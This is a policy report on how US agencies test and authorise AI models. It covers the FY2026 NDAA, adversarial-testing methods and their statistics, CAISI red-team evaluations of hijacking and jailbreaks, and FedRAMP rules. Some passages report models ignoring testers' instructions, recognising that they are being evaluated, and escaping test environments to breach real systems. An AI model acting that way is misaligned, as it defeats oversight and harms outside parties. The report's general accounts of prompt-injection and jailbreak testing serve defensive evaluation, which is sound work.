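Section 1512 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, reprinted in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI. The policy was due on June 16, 2026, 180 days after the act became law on December 18, 2025. The policy must include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems, and staff training.

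The law names seven threats that the policy must address. The 2025 guide covers some of them better than others.

| Threat named in section 1512 | Treatment in the 2025 guide |
|---|---|
| Model serialization attacks (code hidden in a model file that runs when software loads it) | Not named, though scans and integrity checks may catch some |
| Model tampering | Covered, mainly as model poisoning during development |
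| Data leakage | Covered, as inference attacks and exfiltration |
| Prompt injection | "Injection attacks" are listed without saying whether they include this kind |
| Model extraction | Named, with no control linked to it |
| Jailbreaks | Not named |
| Supply chain attacks | Covered, with several supply chain controls |

The list reflects the spread of language models. Prompt injection and jailbreaks matter little for the résumé screener, which only returns a number. The law's list omits evasion, the attack applicants are most likely to try, but it isn't exhaustive, so the department could include evasion.

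The department also had to review its existing practices and report to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees by August 31, 2026. The report had to identify gaps in protection against threats specific to AI and assess the risks from unauthorized AI software and models from foreign countries of concern. It had to evaluate commercial tools that protect AI while it runs and list any new powers or money the department needed. Three weeks before the deadline, the department had not yet delivered the report to Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

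No public copy of the policy or the report could be found as of early December 2026. The department may still have met its deadlines, because the law requires it to send the report to the committees but not to publish it, and the department keeps some of its cybersecurity instructions behind a login. But a company that wants to sell the department a model has only the 2025 guide to plan around.

Other sections of the same act also affect model assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1521, which sets mandatory timelines for authorizing officials who handle cloud-hosted systems, and section 1513, which covers security requirements in procurement. Section 1533 creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing models, with standards for performance,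 testing procedures and security requirements. This framework could supply the common criteria that the guide lacks, and would put performance and security in one document. However, Lawfare suggests that it could focus less on safety than the law's wording implies, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to target anything that slows down AI.

### The new construct and the old framework

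In September 2025 the Department of War announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, saying that the old framework relied too heavily on "static checklists" and manual work. The construct has five phases and ten principles, including automation, continuous monitoring and reuse of assessments. The Department of Defense's chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, labels each phase with the old framework's steps.

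| Phase | Old steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorize, select | The program chooses its security requirements and forms a team |
| Build | Implement | Engineers build the system and begin sending data to the monitoring tools |
| Test | Assess | Assessors use automated reports, and testers attack high-risk systems |
| Onboard | Authorize | A cybersecurity service provider reviews the risk, checks critical controls and connects the system to monitoring |
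| Operations | Monitor | Staff watch live dashboards, and a watch officer can disconnect a high-risk system |

The cybersecurity service provider, an organization that defends the department's networks, takes on a larger role. It can connect a system fully, or partially with isolation and further review. Neither the announcement nor the chart mentions AI models, so programs still have to rely on the 2025 guide to assess them. The construct emphasizes automation, which may help with the server and database because tools can check their settings every hour. It helps less with the screener's weights unless someone also builds an automated test of the scores.

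The construct has not replaced the old framework. In November 2025, the department's official list of cybersecurity policies, CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), still included the instruction that requires the old framework. According to AFCEA's *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*, the initial release was a two-page outline and a graphic, and a government shutdown delayed the implementation plan. In the same article, Magdalena LoGrande of the contractor Sigma Defense asked whether the construct was "just a name change" and said that the old framework had been moving in the same direction but lacked enforcement and support from leaders.

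In spring 2026, Aaron Bishop, McKeown's successor as security chief, still described the old framework as the current process. He called it "1990s mentality" and promised reform over the coming months (GovConWire, *DOW Preparing Major Overhaul of Cybersecurity Compliance Process, CISO Says*, 2026). In a July memo, the department set minimum requirements for cybersecurity service providers, including a 72-hour limit for triaging an incident (Edwards, *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements*, 2026). The memo may help prepare for the construct, which depends on these providers. But the old framework still governed the ATO when Carroll published her brief in August.

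### What the June 2026 memorandum adds

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, requires that AI for the military, the intelligence agencies and others with national security work be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. By that definition, the Navy's assurance of the screener has to cover how it handles doctored résumés, whether or not the authorizing official is responsible for performance.

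The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Such a contract clause would prohibit the contractor from delivering new model weights without that knowledge and approval. The clause would be harder to apply to a commercial model that its supplier updates for all customers at once, unless the government receives a fixed version.

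Three of the documents the president ordered directly concern model assessment. By September 3, the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB were to issue a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, because M-25-21 doesn't cover those systems. The policy should match the civilian rules as far as appropriate, so a targeting model could get something like the second review that M-25-21 requires for a high-impact hiring tool. By October 3, defense and intelligence leaders were to develop baseline AI security practices and submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI.

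The testing methods could help the most in settling how much evidence is enough, because they would give assessors a procedure to follow instead of a list of controls to choose from. White House officials review the methods before publication. Some methods may be classified, so a company without a security clearance might not see the test its model has to pass.

The same memorandum calls for getting the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy had already set what *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School study by Courtney, calls a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement", which aims to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. In that month, a program would have to scan the software, test the model, document its training and get the assessor to approve the package. Attack tests that adapt to the model's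 responses take time to design, and programs can easily skip them where no rule requires them.

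## Testing a model's resistance to attack

An agency can look for security weaknesses in the résumé screener with a vulnerability scan, a penetration test or an adversarial test. A scan checks the software for previously reported flaws. In a penetration test, people try to break into the system. An adversarial test measures how often an attacker can make the model fail. Federal rules require scans of every system and penetration tests of some, but mostly leave adversarial testing up to the agency.

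### What each test can find

Scanners work from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each reported flaw a number. Databases built on the list record which versions of a product have each flaw, so a scanner can identify the software and version on a machine and look up its known flaws. If the screener's web form runs on an old copy of the NGINX web server, the scan should report CVE-2021-23017, which can let an attacker take over a machine by changing a few bytes of network traffic. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa cite that flaw as evidence that a tiny change in input can drastically change how ordinary software behaves, too. Both were officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps other agencies defend their networks.

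A scan takes little effort, and two assessors with the same scanner will get nearly the same result. But no scan will report the screener's susceptibility to certain keywords, because that flaw has no CVE number.

A penetration tester combines small flaws the way an intruder would. The tester might find that the upload page accepts a type of file it should reject, use one to run code on the server, and find a password there for the storage that holds the model's weights. None of these flaws has to be on the CVE list. Testers work for an agreed number of days under agreed rules, so a clean report shows only that they did not get in under those conditions.

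CA-8 covers penetration testing of the agency's own system. Under SA-11(5), the developer does the testing, at a level of rigor the agency sets, so the contractor's software can be tested before delivery. In either case, a tester who replaces the model's weights has shown that someone could tamper with the model. An ordinary penetration test would stop there, without checking whether a doctored résumé can fool the model with its original weights.

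In an adversarial test of a résumé-ranking system, the tester submits altered résumés through the form applicants use and counts how many reach the top of the ranking.

| Test | What it finds in the résumé screener | What it misses | Federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan (RA-5) | Outdated libraries and serving software | Unlisted flaws, and anything the model learned | In the baseline at every impact level |
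| Penetration test (CA-8) | Mistakes that together let someone into the system | Attacks that use the application form as intended | In the baseline only for high-impact systems |
| Developer's penetration test (SA-11(5)) | Similar mistakes in the contractor's software | The same attacks through the application form | In no baseline |
| Adversarial test of the model | How often doctored résumés rank near the top | Flaws in the server, and attacks that nobody tried | In no baseline |

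"High-impact" in the table refers to the FIPS 199 rating, so the moderate-impact screener needs scans but not a penetration test. OMB's pre-deployment testing rule doesn't add that requirement, and NIST's planned overlays and the Defense Department's guide are not binding, so an authorizing official who wants an adversarial test has to ask for one.

### CISA's position on red teaming

In a post dated November 26, 2024 (Baksh, 2024, *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for 'red-teaming' AI*), Spring and Bawa argued that agencies already have the right process for testing AI. They defined AI red teaming as a third-party safety and security evaluation and placed it within testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the established name for checking that software works and suits its purpose. Under their definition, a contractor's attack on its own AI screening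 tool wouldn't count as red teaming.

Ordinary software shares three traits that are often said to set AI apart. It can kill people. In 1986 a flaw in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. It also has to cope with unexpected conditions, as automatic brakes do on a slick road. And it can be unpredictable, because some flaws, including the Therac-25's, appear only when operations happen to run in a particular order.

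The argument is convincing about how to organize testing, because an agency that tests the screener's database and its model under one plan, with one staff and one report, saves money and is less likely to leave something out. It is weaker about how to judge the results. Programmers can confirm that they have fixed a flaw like the Therac-25's, but a tester of the screener can only report a failure rate, and the authorizing official has to decide whether it is low enough. Spring and Bawa accept that AI needs its own tools and techniques, but they don't discuss how an official should make that decision.

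Their post is not a requirement. CISA offers penetration tests and scans to agencies and other partners, and by late 2024 some had begun asking it to test language models.

### How an adversarial test works

In July 2026, NIST's testing center for commercial AI, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a detailed example, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. It covers a language model whose weights anyone can download, made by the Beijing company Z.ai. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

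Testers begin with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they know and control, and what they want to achieve. For the screener, the obvious attacker is an applicant who has read the job announcement, controls one résumé and never sees a score. The agency might also test against a stronger attacker who has a copy of the model's weights. If the first attacker succeeds 1 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the screener's security depends heavily on keeping the weights secret.

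In CAISI's main test, the attacker plants instructions in an e-mail, a calendar event or a document that an AI agent built on the model reads while doing office work. The office is simulated, and the e-mails and documents are synthetic.

The threat model also determines which version of the system to attack. CAISI tested American models with the developers' filters on, as the public gets them. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as an organization hosting the model might, and warned that tests through Z.ai's service could give different results. A published rate may therefore not apply to an agency's setup, and an agency that uses a different filter needs to repeat the test.

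Next, the testers assemble the attacks. CAISI started with 31 public attacks and used whichever one worked best against each model. It chose the best attack on one set of scenarios and measured its success rate on another, because the attack with the highest score on the first set is partly lucky. If each of 31 attacks really works 5 percent of the time and the tester tries each on the same 20 scenarios, then about nine times out of ten at least one attack will succeed on three or more of them, for an apparent rate of 15 percent or higher. Testing that attack on new scenarios removes the error.

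Defenses that stop public attacks often fail against attackers who adapt, so CAISI also used an automated system to search for attacks suited to each model. The system tried one candidate at a time and recorded the success rate of the best so far. Because chance can also affect the results of such a search, CAISI ran it five times and reported the median and the spread. This part of the test was narrower, with only one attacker task and one place to plant the attacker's instructions.

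The testers must also decide what counts as a successful attack before they start. For the screener, they could count any doctored résumé whose score rises by five points, or only those that reach the top 50, whom the agency interviews. The second definition is closer to the harm, which is that an applicant gets an interview by cheating. Under either definition, they also need to score the original résumé, both to measure the rise and to check whether the applicant would have reached the top 50 without cheating.

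A poor definition of a successful attack can exaggerate or hide a problem. When CAISI tested whether jailbreaks could get GLM-5.2 to help with cyberattacks, it measured both how often the model complied and how many relevant details each answer contained. The most effective jailbreak tended to make the answers less detailed. Measuring only compliance would have counted a vague reply the same as a working plan.

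Models can also succeed at a test by breaking its rules. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to. According to the Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the researchers warned that a test that records only success could miss this. An agency that uses a model to generate attacks should have someone read a sample of the recorded successes.

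The final report should list the model version, the filters, the attacks, the definition of success and the number of attempts, so that another assessor can repeat the test. It should give the result for each attack as well as the average. CAISI documents the numerical precision at which it ran GLM-5.2 and the computing budgets for some tests. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's own benchmark scores to rule out a setup error. For the screener, the agency could add a cryptographic hash of the weights file, so that a later assessor can tell whether the report describes the model in use.

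### How many attempts are enough

Suppose testers attack the screener 300 times and never succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. That is about 4.9 percent when p is 1 percent, and lower when p is higher. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true attack success rate is below about 1 percent, but they can't say it is zero. For other test sizes with no successful attacks, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

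The same calculation applies to attackers. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 300 independent attempts have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of producing at least one success. So a test in which all 300 attempts fail can't rule out a success rate high enough that at least one of 300 cheating applicants would very probably get through.

The next table assumes that 100 of the 5,000 applicants for a job doctor their résumés.

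| Test attempts, none successful | Highest rate still plausible (95 percent confidence) | Chance, at that rate, that at least one of 100 cheaters succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 percent | more than 99.9 percent |
| 100 | 3.0 percent | 95 percent |
| 300 | 1.0 percent | 63 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 10 percent |

To keep the last figure at 10 percent or less, the testers need about 28 clean attempts for every attempt they expect from real attackers. That is easy for the screener, which can score thousands of résumés quickly, but expensive for an AI agent that may take many steps to finish one task. The agency also has to decide how much one successful attack matters. A leaked database of home addresses does much more harm than an undeserved interview, which is a small mistake that the interviewer may correct.

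Some attacks usually succeed in testing, and chance affects those results as well. Under the sample contract for SA-15(1), the screener fails if more than 10 of 500 doctored résumés reach the top 1 percent, a limit of 2 percent. A screener with a true rate of 3 percent would pass about one time in nine, and one with a true rate of exactly 2 percent would fail about four times in ten. A larger test would reduce both errors, and the contract should set the size in advance so that neither side can keep testing until it gets the result it wants.

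All these figures assume that each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often false for models. The screener gives the same résumé the same score every time, so submitting one doctored résumé 300 times amounts to a single attempt. Language models usually vary their answers, which makes repetition worthwhile, but 300 attempts might consist of 10 kinds of attack repeated 30 times each. Such a test provides little evidence about any other kind of attack. Even if the 10 were a random sample of all possible attacks and none succeeded, the result would be consistent with as many as 26 percent of attacks working.

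In a test by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), repeating each attack several times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, two attempts would have been enough to reach 82 percent. The actual increase was smaller, which suggests that some attacks worked almost every time and others almost never. Averages like these don't show which attacks are reliable, which is the information a defender needs most.

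Real attackers also learn from failure and from one another. An applicant who finds a phrase that works may post it online, and 100 applicants who copy it will all succeed or all fail. CAISI found that an upgraded model resisted older hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but NIST reports that attacks written for the new model raised the success rate sharply. According to NIST, attacks that beat the more robust models in a public red-teaming competition were especially likely to work on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. Testers can therefore borrow attacks that have beaten strong models, and an agency shouldn't count on a second, weaker model to catch what the first one misses.

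Better statistics can account for some of this, for example by estimating how much attacks differ from one another, but they can't correct for attacks that the testers never thought of. NIST's report AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyze their results, according to a NIST summary.

### What government evaluators have measured

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI built agents on the models and planted malicious instructions in their simulated work. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents using leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some agents sent phishing e-mails or ran malware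 in the simulation. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

The gap between DeepSeek's models and their US rivals is too large to be an accident of sampling, but NIST's announcement gives the hijacking result only as a ratio. A twelvefold difference could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or 96 percent against 8 percent, and a buyer would react very differently to the two. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that the testers ran downloaded weights instead of using the vendor's service, so the results describe the model without any filters DeepSeek might add. The announcement also quotes the Commerce Secretary's view that "American AI dominates". The center tested what the administration asked it to test, so the choice of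 models partly reflects that view, but the measurements don't depend on it.

GLM-5.2 did much better ten months later. None of the 31 public attacks hijacked it. It resisted the automated search longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American models with private weights. CAISI concluded only that it was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models, which is reasonable because the automated search covered so little of the office simulation.

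The jailbreak tests of GLM-5.2 are harder to interpret. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of 10 tasks that asked it to build working attacks on a browser component without stating a malicious purpose. With only 10 tasks, the true refusal rate could be as high as 26 percent, so the result is clear but imprecise. Anyone who runs the weights can also remove the model's refusals entirely. For an agency that hosts the model, refusals matter less than resistance to hijacking, because the main threat is an outsider who plants instructions in a document, not the agency's own staff.

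CAISI's other 2026 evaluations mostly measure what models can do. Its May assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covered capability and cost and included no attack on the model. DeepSeek's published results put the model level with American models about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, which it had committed to before seeing any results and which included unpublished tests, the model matched an American one about eight months old. The difference is a warning to agencies about vendors' own figures, including those for resistance to attack, because a supplier that chooses its own tests can pick flattering ones.

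In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, on 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20. In 10 attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 finished once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. With one success in 10 attempts, the true completion rate could be from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The comparison of average steps is more reliable because every attempt contributes to it. The simulated network had no defenders, so finishing the attack doesn't show that the model could break into a well-run agency.

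CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on September 17, 2026. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work, about four months behind leading American systems, The Straits Times reports. Twelve days later, Anthropic researchers published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated cases and never got past those of the Claude models tested. Anthropic sells Claude, so an agency should give the comparison less weight than a government test, but the GLM-5.3 result matches CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 didn't refuse exploit work.

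An agency choosing a model needs to know whether strangers can manipulate it, and a score for hacking skill doesn't measure that. A model that is good at hacking may still be easy to fool. CAISI's newest public test of resistance to hijacking is still its test of GLM-5.2. On November 24, 2026, NIST opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. Uplift means how much more a person can do with a model's help than alone, so the draft also concerns misuse rather than attacks on the model.

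### Tests for agencies that buy models

CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, to help evaluate AI at the point of purchase. According to NIST, the work is for USAi, GSA's shared service for agencies that want to try commercial models. As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have published results for buyers. Most of CAISI's detailed public reports concern Chinese models, which federal agencies are unlikely to buy. The fiscal 2026 defense act bans DeepSeek's models throughout the Defense Department (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The reports include American models for comparison, which helps a little, but developers replace those models within months.

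CAISI has tested at least one American product more closely. It found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws quickly. brainai-pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) summarizes OpenAI's account of the testing. OpenAI gave the testers access voluntarily, and an agency buying a product can't count on the same cooperation unless the contract requires it.

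The center may be too small to test models for every agency. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director, according to *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a November 2026 Associated Press report. The report also says that the center had stopped publishing its research and that Congress started asking why in August. The first claim seems too strong, given the GLM-5.3 assessment in September and the draft on uplift in November, but agencies still can't assume a steady supply of public results. Former officials told the reporters that a White House office had asked the center to begin reporting to it informally, which critics fear could soften the center's findings.

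The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but had not published it by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Agencies need to be able to read a test to cite it. Keeping the questions secret can still be useful, because developers can train on a published test. Scale AI, which built a 600-question chemistry test with the center, told FedScoop that the government needs questions models have never seen. An agency could meet both needs by publishing its method, attempt counts and pass limit while keeping the test résumés private.

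### The Defense Department's assessment framework

Congress ordered a more systematic approach in section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act. A team led by the department's chief digital and AI officer will write an assessment framework. It must cover standards for performance, testing and security, documentation of how developers built the model, methods of validation, and compliance with ethical principles (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The team must also set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use, so a targeting aid should get closer scrutiny than a tool that drafts memos.

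| Deadline | What the act requires |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | The department forms the team |
| January 1, 2027 | The department names leads for specialized areas |
| June 1, 2027 | The team finishes the framework |
| January 1, 2028 | The department finishes assessing its major AI systems |

The act sets no minimum score and no number of test attempts. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, because thresholds in a statute go out of date and are hard to change, but they think Congress should have explained vague terms such as "governance structures". They also point out that developers release new leading models many times a year and that the department is trying to field them within 30 days. A model bought in December 2026 may no longer be in use by the time anyone applies the framework to it.

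The act's definition of a major system excludes any system with fewer than 500 users in the department each year, along with those used only for research and testing. If only 40 Navy personnel specialists use the résumé screener, it would not count as major, even though it ranks thousands of applicants. Basumallik and colleagues worry more about very powerful systems that may be available to only a few people. The department could still apply the framework to systems with fewer users, but the act leaves unclear how far it must. Kraus writes that section 6603 separately requires risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies.

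If each official sets their own acceptable attack success rate, programs can reuse one another's reports only if every report states the threat model, the number of distinct attacks and the number of attempts. The team could require reports to include all three.

### Models that recognize a test

A test result is useful only if the model behaves the same way once deployed. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which looks for misbehavior by the model itself. Its good behavior in the test might partly reflect that suspicion, and the testers can't easily tell how much, though the finding doesn't prove that the model acted differently as a result.

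The résumé screener doesn't have this problem, because it computes a score from the words in a résumé and can't represent whether a test is under way. A language model that summarizes applications might be able to recognize a test. If the planted instruction looks like part of a red-teaming exercise, the model may ignore it for that reason and follow a more natural one later. The opposite error is also possible, because a model that takes the situation for a harmless exercise may follow an instruction it would otherwise have ignored.

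In practice, an agency can make the test look like ordinary work. Testers can hide the planted sentence among realistic résumés, use the production instructions and filters, and avoid names such as "Test Applicant 7". They can also run the same attacks in an obviously artificial setting and a realistic one, and treat a large difference in results as a warning. The report could also state how often the model's output mentions a possible test, though this figure is a minimum because a model may not mention everything that affects its answer.

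Evaluators told NPR that they can often learn little from test results about behavior outside the exact setting of the test. Models' ability to recognize tests adds to this older problem. Anka Reuel of Stanford University said the uncertainty grows as testers move from a single model to a complete system and then to several agents working together, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Agencies still have good reason to test the complete system, because that is what they authorize. But they should expect the measured rate to shift after deployment, and they should ask for a new test when the instructions, filters or tools change as well as when the weights do.

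### Keeping a test from doing harm

A test that asks a model to attack a target can cause real damage if the model can reach systems outside the test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into real systems outside the test. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. OpenAI's evaluation agents also escaped a test environment in mid-2026 and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

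Instructions to an agent are therefore no substitute for network barriers. The Vanguard's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published on October 16, 2026, for organizations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. Under these practices, testers should give an agent access only to what the task needs, use machines they can discard afterward, and block all network connections except those on a short approved list. They should also attack these barriers themselves before the test, place decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches something outside its limits, and have a plan for shutting the test down if the monitoring fails.

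The agencies wrote the practices for tests more dangerous than most agencies will run. The résumé screener only returns a number, so an adversarial test of it can't spread anywhere, and its main risk is exposing real résumés to the testers. But if an agent can send e-mail, a planted instruction that works in the test could make it send a real rejection letter or forward a real file. Before testing such an agent, an assessor should try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, and confirm and record that the attempt fails. The agency should also treat the test environment as a system with its own authorization boundary, even when a contractor runs it, and say in the contract who must report an escape and how soon.

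Isolation makes realistic testing harder. A sealed environment with three e-mails and no working links is easy to recognize as a test, but connecting the system to the live mail server is dangerous. Testers can get most of the realism and most of the safety by building a closed copy of the system, with enough invented correspondence to resemble a working office and a mail server that accepts messages but never delivers them. This costs more than any scan, so officials will probably reserve it for agents and for uses where a single successful attack would do serious harm.

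## What suppliers and cloud services must show

An agency that uses a language model over the internet can test it by attacking it from outside, but it depends on the supplier to show who can replace the weights in the company's data center and which web pages the model was trained on. For cloud services, the government gathers much of this evidence once, through FedRAMP, and lets every agency reuse it. When a model arrives as software, or a contractor builds it to order, each agency has to ask for its own evidence. Since January 2026, OMB has let each agency decide most of what to ask for.

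### FedRAMP certifies and agencies authorize

FedRAMP is meant to let agencies share one examination of a cloud service, so that 30 agencies that want the same chat assistant don't each have to examine the same servers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) dates the program to 2011. The provider assembles a package of evidence, an independent assessor usually checks it, and FedRAMP reviews the result. Each agency's authorizing official then reads the package and decides whether to accept the risk of using the service for that agency's purposes.

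In *What's Changing in 2026*, FedRAMP complains that too many people inside and outside government mistook a "FedRAMP authorization" for a blanket acceptance of risk. It now calls its approval a certification and leaves the word "authorization" to the agencies. It has also stopped labeling cloud services low, moderate or high, because FIPS 200 requires each agency to rate its own system. Services now fall into four classes, A to D, in order of increasing assurance. Class A is a pilot level, and Classes B, C and D correspond to the old low, moderate and high labels.

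Suppose the résumé agency wants to build its summary tool on a commercial chat assistant. It rates the tool as moderate-impact and looks for a Class C service. The FedRAMP package covers the provider's side, and the agency's own ATO covers the instructions it gives the model, the staff accounts and the connection to the applicant database.

### The 20x route

FedRAMP certifies services in two ways. The older route, Rev5, is named for the fifth revision of SP 800-53. The provider documents how it implements each control in a baseline, and an assessor checks the documents against the system. Providers have usually needed an agency to sponsor them and sign the first ATO. GSA, which houses FedRAMP, announced the second route, 20x, in March 2025. GSA's *AI in action* (2025) lists the end of the sponsor requirement for AI services among the benefits of 20x. This could help a young company with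 a new model, which may well have no agency customer to sponsor it.

Under 20x, a provider must meet Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of a security result. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (December 2026) lists 46 of them under ten headings, from staff training to recovery after an outage. One calls for the provider to review whether its systems limit both incoming and outgoing network traffic. The provider could demonstrate this with a program that lists the open network ports on every server, compares them with a permitted list and saves the result as JSON, a text format that other programs can read. An agency could then load results from several providers into one tool without retyping them.

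The amount of evidence depends on the class. FedRAMP (2026) sets these minimums for 20x services:

| Class | Old label | Automated checks for each indicator | History of results | How often the provider rechecks its systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pilot | Optional | Optional | Monthly, recommended |
| B | Low | At least 1, recommended | Recommended | Every 7 days |
| C | Moderate | At least 2 | 6 months | Every 3 days |
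| D | High | At least 4 | 18 months | None listed |

If all 46 indicators apply, a Class C provider needs at least 92 automated checks. A new service without six months of history must show that it can collect that history. A Class A provider needs a recent assessment under another scheme, such as SOC 2 Type II (a private audit of a company's controls), and has to address only seven of the indicators.

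Measurements are an improvement for ordinary safeguards. Under Rev5, an assessor might not notice until the next annual review that a system deletes its logs too early. Automated checks would find the error within days, but they don't help anyone judge whether a summary of a résumé is fair.

FedRAMP (2026) also defines "deterministic telemetry" as factual, reproducible data that comes directly from the system. Output from a generative model doesn't qualify, so a provider can't submit a chatbot's description of its servers as a record of them. An attack success rate doesn't fit the definition neatly, because a language model may respond differently to the same attack the next time. Testers could still record each attempt and its outcome exactly, but the resulting percentage would not be a fixed property of the system.

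### The Consolidated Rules for 2026

FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules on June 24, 2026. The next day, its *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x was no longer a pilot. The rules put the requirements for the 20x and Rev5 routes in one place and phase out new Rev5 certifications. The main dates come from the rules, FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026* and Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*.

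| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 4, 2026 | The rules apply to new 20x certifications |
| August 3, 2026 | FedRAMP opens 20x applications for Class A |
| August 31, 2026 | FedRAMP opens 20x applications for Classes B and C |
| December 7, 2026 | Rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities apply, with a grace period to March 7, 2027 |
| January 1, 2027 | The Consolidated Rules become mandatory for every provider |
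| June 11, 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
| February 1, 2028 | The last grace periods end, and services that don't comply lose their certification |
| December 31, 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications remain valid until at least this date |

The new route had barely begun by early December 2026. The first full 20x Class C certification came on November 2, according to FedRAMP's change log (FedRAMP (2026)), and the program was still consulting on a Class D pilot in October. Since October 21, its online marketplace has shown which services hold only a pilot certification.

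FedRAMP also proposed machine-readable evidence for Rev5 services. Its *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) acknowledges that most commenters had deep concerns about converting years of manual paperwork. FedRAMP gave providers more time and planned to require full machine-readable packages only from Class D services. It kept the idea because agencies could otherwise get current measurements from new 20x providers but only written descriptions from the more than 500 services certified under Rev5.

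In Rev5, FedRAMP has also removed most of the values it used to fill in for the blanks in SP 800-53, so providers set their own. An agency can no longer assume that a certified service scans its systems at a frequency FedRAMP chose, and needs to look up the provider's figure.

The program also replaced the POA&M for cloud services with a list of accepted weaknesses, reasoning that providers mostly used POA&Ms to accept weaknesses for a long time anyway. This could suit AI better, because a POA&M may omit a lasting weakness such as a model's susceptibility to prompt injection. A company that counts this susceptibility as a weakness would naturally record it in the new list.

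### Priority for AI services

In August 2025 the Chief Information Officers Council, a group of agency technology chiefs, urgently asked FedRAMP to prioritize conversational AI. GSA announced the new priority on August 25. FedRAMP (2025) had set five criteria a week earlier. To qualify, a service had to offer business features such as single sign-on, keep customers' data separate, show demand from at least five large agencies or have the Council's recommendation, be available through GSA's main contract catalog, and be able to finish a 20x authorization within two months.

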